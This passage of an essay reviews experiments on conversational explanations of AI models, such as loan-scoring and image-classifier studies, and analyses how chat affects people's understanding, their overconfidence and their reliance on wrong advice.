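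The loop by He and Martens, described earlier, corrected errors more successfully. Its reviewer could check the text against a table of SHAP values, which gave each revision a definite target. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses predictions as the target instead. One agent writes an explanation, another makes predictions, and a third reflects on the outcome, with the aim of producing a range of explanations. But an explanation that helps to predict outcomes in the world does not necessarily describe how a particular black box works.

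An agent can test an explanation of a black box more directly by making a claim about the black box and querying it on cases that could prove the claim wrong. Poorly chosen cases can fail to expose a false claim. For example, an agent that suspects a clean history always adds 0.35 might test this on Anna and on someone with the higher income and low debt, and find a gain of 0.35 both times. One query about an applicant with the lower income would show the claim is false.

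Agents have trouble with this step in a related field. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested them on explaining small parts of language models, with access to the models' internals that black-box methods don't have. The stronger agents usually proposed well-grounded explanations, but they often failed to validate them because their plans left out necessary tests or their code didn't run properly. The paper recommends that human reviewers also see the incomplete and failed tests.

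## What follow-up questions add: the experiments

TalkToModel and the heart disease assistant of Barbu and colleagues mainly helped people look up facts about a model. A loan officer also has to remember what they learned from earlier explanations, notice when the model is wrong, and avoid reading more into an explanation than it contains. Experiments on these abilities have given conflicting results.

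### Chat compared with rereading and with written answers

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussing an explanation helps people use it. Their 60 participants came from a range of university subjects, and none had been involved in research on explanations. Each participant had to pick which of three image classifiers they thought would do best on new pictures. The classifiers were 84%, 72% and 57% accurate, but they gave identical labels to the five test pictures, so only their explanations differed. Each person saw explanations from one of four methods: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method that produces heat-maps).

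After this first test, a third of the participants spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation and a description of the method behind it. Another third spent about as long discussing the same material with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also process images. The last third did the same with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 further trained on conversations about explanations. The model generated these conversations itself, and a filter removed many of their factual errors. Everyone then took the test again. The table averages the results over the four explanation methods.

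| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.30 | +0.88 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The changes in accuracy differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 20 people, so LLaVA-1.5's smaller gain could easily be due to chance. EMCEE's gain ranged from 12 percentage points for Grad-CAM, which people already read well, to 32 for SHAP. These figures are very uncertain because each comes from five people.

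The choice of pictures limits what we can conclude from the gain. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations, such as highlights on features unique to the animal. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can read an explanation, but it also means that the classifier with the most plausible explanation was always the right choice. They acknowledge that real explanations don't always help people choose between models. If a poor classifier happened to highlight the right parts of the animal, people who had learned to pick the most plausible explanation would choose the wrong model.

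The people who chatted also got information that the rereading group lacked. Of the 358 questions they asked, 87 were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. A written glossary might have answered many of these, perhaps more reliably. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each model and judged about a sixth of EMCEE's and more than a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually wrong.

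Kruschel and colleagues made the fairer comparison in their bike-rental experiment. Some of their 42 participants could chat with an assistant that had access to the prediction model. The rest could read fixed answers to common questions, which covered the topics the assistant was designed to handle. Participants had this help only during practice, so the final test measured what they had learned.

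| | Chat | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (bikes) | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but their data do not rule out a useful advantage for either chat or the written answers. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error from about 10 bikes in favour of chat to about 15 in favour of the written answers. Differences of that size would matter because participants as a whole beat the model by only 21 bikes.

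The experiment may also have given people little reason to ask questions, because the model was interpretable by design and its plots already showed how it worked. Participants made only modest use of the help. Every group got some form of help, so we also don't know whether the written answers were useful. "As good as written answers" could therefore mean that neither kind of help had any effect.

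### Following wrong advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) examines decisions rather than understanding. In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right in seven of the ten cases.

One group got only the advice. The other four could also get five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots, but through different interfaces:

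- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation
- a chat in which people picked questions from a menu
- a similar menu chat that also compared the explanations with the features people had named as reasons for their own first decision
- a chat with an agent based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in which people could type any question.

Because the decision is yes or no, exactly one side is right whenever a person and the AI disagree. He et al. could therefore measure two kinds of good judgement separately: how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI disagreed.

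| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat with own reasons | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

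The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a loan officer working alone is wrong in three of the seven cases where the AI is right, and right in two of the three where it is wrong, for six correct decisions out of ten. At the advice-only group's rates, the officer would correct about one of their own mistakes but give up about 0.9 right answers, finishing with 6.2 correct decisions. At the menu chat group's rates, they would correct 1.8 mistakes but give up 1.5 right answers, finishing with 6.3. The totals are nearly equal, but the officer who used the chat would miss more of the AI's errors.

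The averages also show how often people were right to overrule the AI. Accepting all ten recommendations would give seven correct decisions. Each justified overruling adds one correct decision, and each unjustified one removes one. People who saw only the advice overruled it in 2.6 cases out of ten, and their accuracy implies that about 0.9 of these overrulings, or roughly a third, were justified. People who had the language-model chat overruled the AI in 1.1 cases, of which about 0.2, or roughly a fifth, were justified. In the other three groups, the share was about a third.

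Someone who overruled the AI at random would be right 30% of the time, so hardly anyone could tell good advice from bad, with or without explanations. The explanations mainly made people overrule the AI less often. This did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, and people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. But a bank that employs loan officers to catch the model's mistakes would get little benefit from them.

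The 11% figure for the language-model chat is less reliable than the others. He and colleagues added that group after registering their plan for the experiment and recruited its members separately, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups. Its members also opened partial dependence plots about a quarter as often as the menu-chat groups did, and used Shapley values, counterfactuals and changed cases more. The mix of explanations may therefore have mattered as much as the fluent writing. Each person also saw only three cases with wrong advice, which makes individual scores very rough. Neither the separate recruitment nor the different mix of explanations affects the drop from 57% to between 23% and 29% in the other groups, and a dashboard was enough to cause that drop.

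The paper's abstract states that chat can lead to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard, but the experiment did not support the hypothesis about understanding. Differences in self-rated understanding were not significant, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the dashboard group on an objective measure. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats either. Kruschel and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that chat helps people find information faster, although its chat users took longer overall. This was partly because the study required them to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation.

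The objective measure is also flawed, because it compares the three features that most influenced a participant's own decision with the SHAP ranking for the AI's advice. An officer who understood the AI perfectly but thought it used the wrong features would get a low score.

### When people think they understand

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their understanding of something complex, such as how a bicycle works, until someone asks for the details. Some of the data fit this account. Participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were no more accurate than others (a correlation of 0.05), and they tended to keep fewer of their right answers (−0.29). But people who are inclined to trust automation also reported better understanding and kept fewer right answers,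 so that inclination could explain some of this pattern.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion directly. They showed people loan applications with a random forest's estimate of each applicant's risk of default. The interface coloured each feature by its Shapley value. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The average ratings of the 107 people who took part online were

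- 4.33 after they had seen the model's predictions without explanations
- 4.75 after they had explored the Shapley values
- 4.61 after they had written down how they thought the model worked
- 4.63 after a quiz in which they had to predict the model's output
- 3.64 after they had seen their quiz results.

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight quiz questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Another 40 people, who did the study with a moderator present, averaged 2.85, and their final ratings were also lower than those they gave after exploring the explanations.

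The ratings were clearly too high, but the explanations probably weren't the main cause. People already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any, and the Shapley values added only 0.42. Everyone saw explanations before taking the quiz, so the experiment can't show whether the Shapley values helped people predict the model at all.

It does show that interaction alone doesn't prevent overconfidence. Participants could load new applications and change an applicant's features to see the new prediction, much as Anna could when she asked about low debt. Adding text may not be enough either. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik tested a similar interface that displayed explanatory sentences when users pointed at a value. Six of the 16 participants did worse than random guessing on a prediction quiz, even though they could consult a summary of the whole model while answering.

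Quiz results corrected people's ratings more reliably than self-explanation did. Having to write down how the model worked led 48% of the people with a moderator to lower their ratings, but only 25% of those online, who had spent less than half as long exploring the explanations. Seeing their quiz results significantly lowered both groups' ratings. A bank could easily give officers a similar quiz before they start using explanations at work. It could ask them to predict the model's decisions on a few applications and then show them the right answers, which it can get by querying the model.

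Some participants also built general rules from a few individual explanations. For example, one concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Rules like this could miss the effect of another feature, so they failed on the next applicant. Participants could therefore form false beliefs about the model even when every explanation they saw was correct.

### Answers that an explanation doesn't contain

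The nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed made many inferences of this kind. When an explanation didn't contain an answer, they often worked one out from assumptions about how the explanation was made:

- Four people thought that a feature's weight showed how the score would change if the feature changed.
- Four thought that the direction of a change in a counterfactual showed whether the feature's current value had helped or hurt the applicant.
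- All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its ICE curve, and all nine assumed that the curve would be similar for other applicants.

At the bank, the last assumption could lead to bad advice. Anna's ICE line for credit history rises from 0.35 to 0.70. An officer who expected the same rise for everyone might tell a lower-income applicant to spend years repairing a credit record, even though this would not raise the applicant's score.

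Seeing several explanations side by side sometimes reinforced a mistake. One participant had ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves, then found that the weights gave a similar order and took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. But the agreement was a coincidence, and the same method could rank the features wrongly for the next applicant.

Xuan and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people to test whether a chatbot could correct such mistakes. Participants saw either feature weights or ICE curves. The baseline group got the explanation with a short note about what it showed. A second group could question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. The third group's chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer it. This design follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception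 more readily if they learn both why it is wrong and what is right.

People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then took a ten-question quiz about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the quiz questions could be answered from the explanation on the screen. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

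| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies a fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature weights, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature weights, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

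Two of the paper's totals for feature weights don't match the separate scores for the four answerable questions and the six "cannot tell" questions. Those scores give totals of 44.3% for the explanation alone and 71.6% for the full chatbot, so the paper must contain an error. The groups rank in the same order with either set of figures.

Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would score 60%, better than the baseline groups and almost as well as the people who learned only the limits of the weights. This makes the total scores hard to interpret by themselves. But people with a chatbot also did better on the answerable questions about weights, so they had not simply become more cautious.

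The instructions may have inflated the gains. They told people with a chatbot to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested helpful questions. This prepared them well for this particular quiz, which came straight afterwards. An officer using an explanation for ordinary work might never think to ask about its limits.

No group used a plain chatbot that just answered questions with suitable explanations. Xuan and colleagues left it out because such a chatbot had failed to correct people in the interviews, but nine interviews are weak grounds for assuming that it would add nothing. No group read the limits as fixed text either, such as a note that a bank could print under every ICE curve saying "this chart applies only to this applicant". The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from learning an explanation's limits and seeing a better one, but not that they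 need a conversation to do so.

A conversation may still be the more practical way to cover less common mistakes, since few people would read a list of everything a chart cannot show. In more than three quarters of their questions to the chatbots, people asked for something that the explanation on the screen couldn't provide. A chatbot can respond to the particular mistake behind a question if it recognizes that mistake. When the researchers checked 100 questions, the full chatbot had chosen a suitable method for 83.

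People who learned only what the feature weights couldn't show understood the weights better than the baseline group did, but rated them as less detailed. The ratings recovered when the chatbot also supplied a fitting explanation. A designer who relied on satisfaction scores might therefore remove the warnings about limits.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Chat helped most clearly when people had to find a fact or interpret an explanation, as in the experiments with image classifiers and credit scores. It showed no clear gain when they had to predict bike rentals or judge loan applicants, which also requires knowledge about the world. A loan officer could learn from a conversation exactly how the model produced Anna's score of 0.35 and still not know whether she would repay a loan. To overrule the model sensibly, the officer needs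 evidence about Anna that the model lacks or misuses, and an explanation can at best show where to look for it.

The comparison groups differed just as much. Zhang and colleagues compared chat with rereading, which gave people nothing new, and Xuan and colleagues compared it with a short note. Both found large gains from chat. Kruschel and colleagues gave the comparison group written answers on the same topics, and the dashboard in the loan experiment offered the same five kinds of explanation as the chats. In those two experiments, chat had no clear advantage in accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit in the first two came from the extra information. People did better with TalkToModel than with a dashboard, but mainly at finding information.

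The choice of measure matters most for trust. Zhang and colleagues count the increase in trust with EMCEE as a success. Their participants never received advice on a decision, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra trust would lead them to accept bad advice. In the loan experiment, where three in ten recommendations were wrong, people with explanations followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

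A bank could settle most of this for its own staff with one experiment. One group of officers would get explanations with written answers to common questions and a list of limits, another would get the same content through a chat, and a third would get only the model's advice. Each officer would need to see far more than three cases where the model's advice was wrong. In some of those cases, the file should contain a clue the model missed, such as a letter showing that the applicant had paid off a recorded debt, so that a careful officer would have a fair chance of catching the error.
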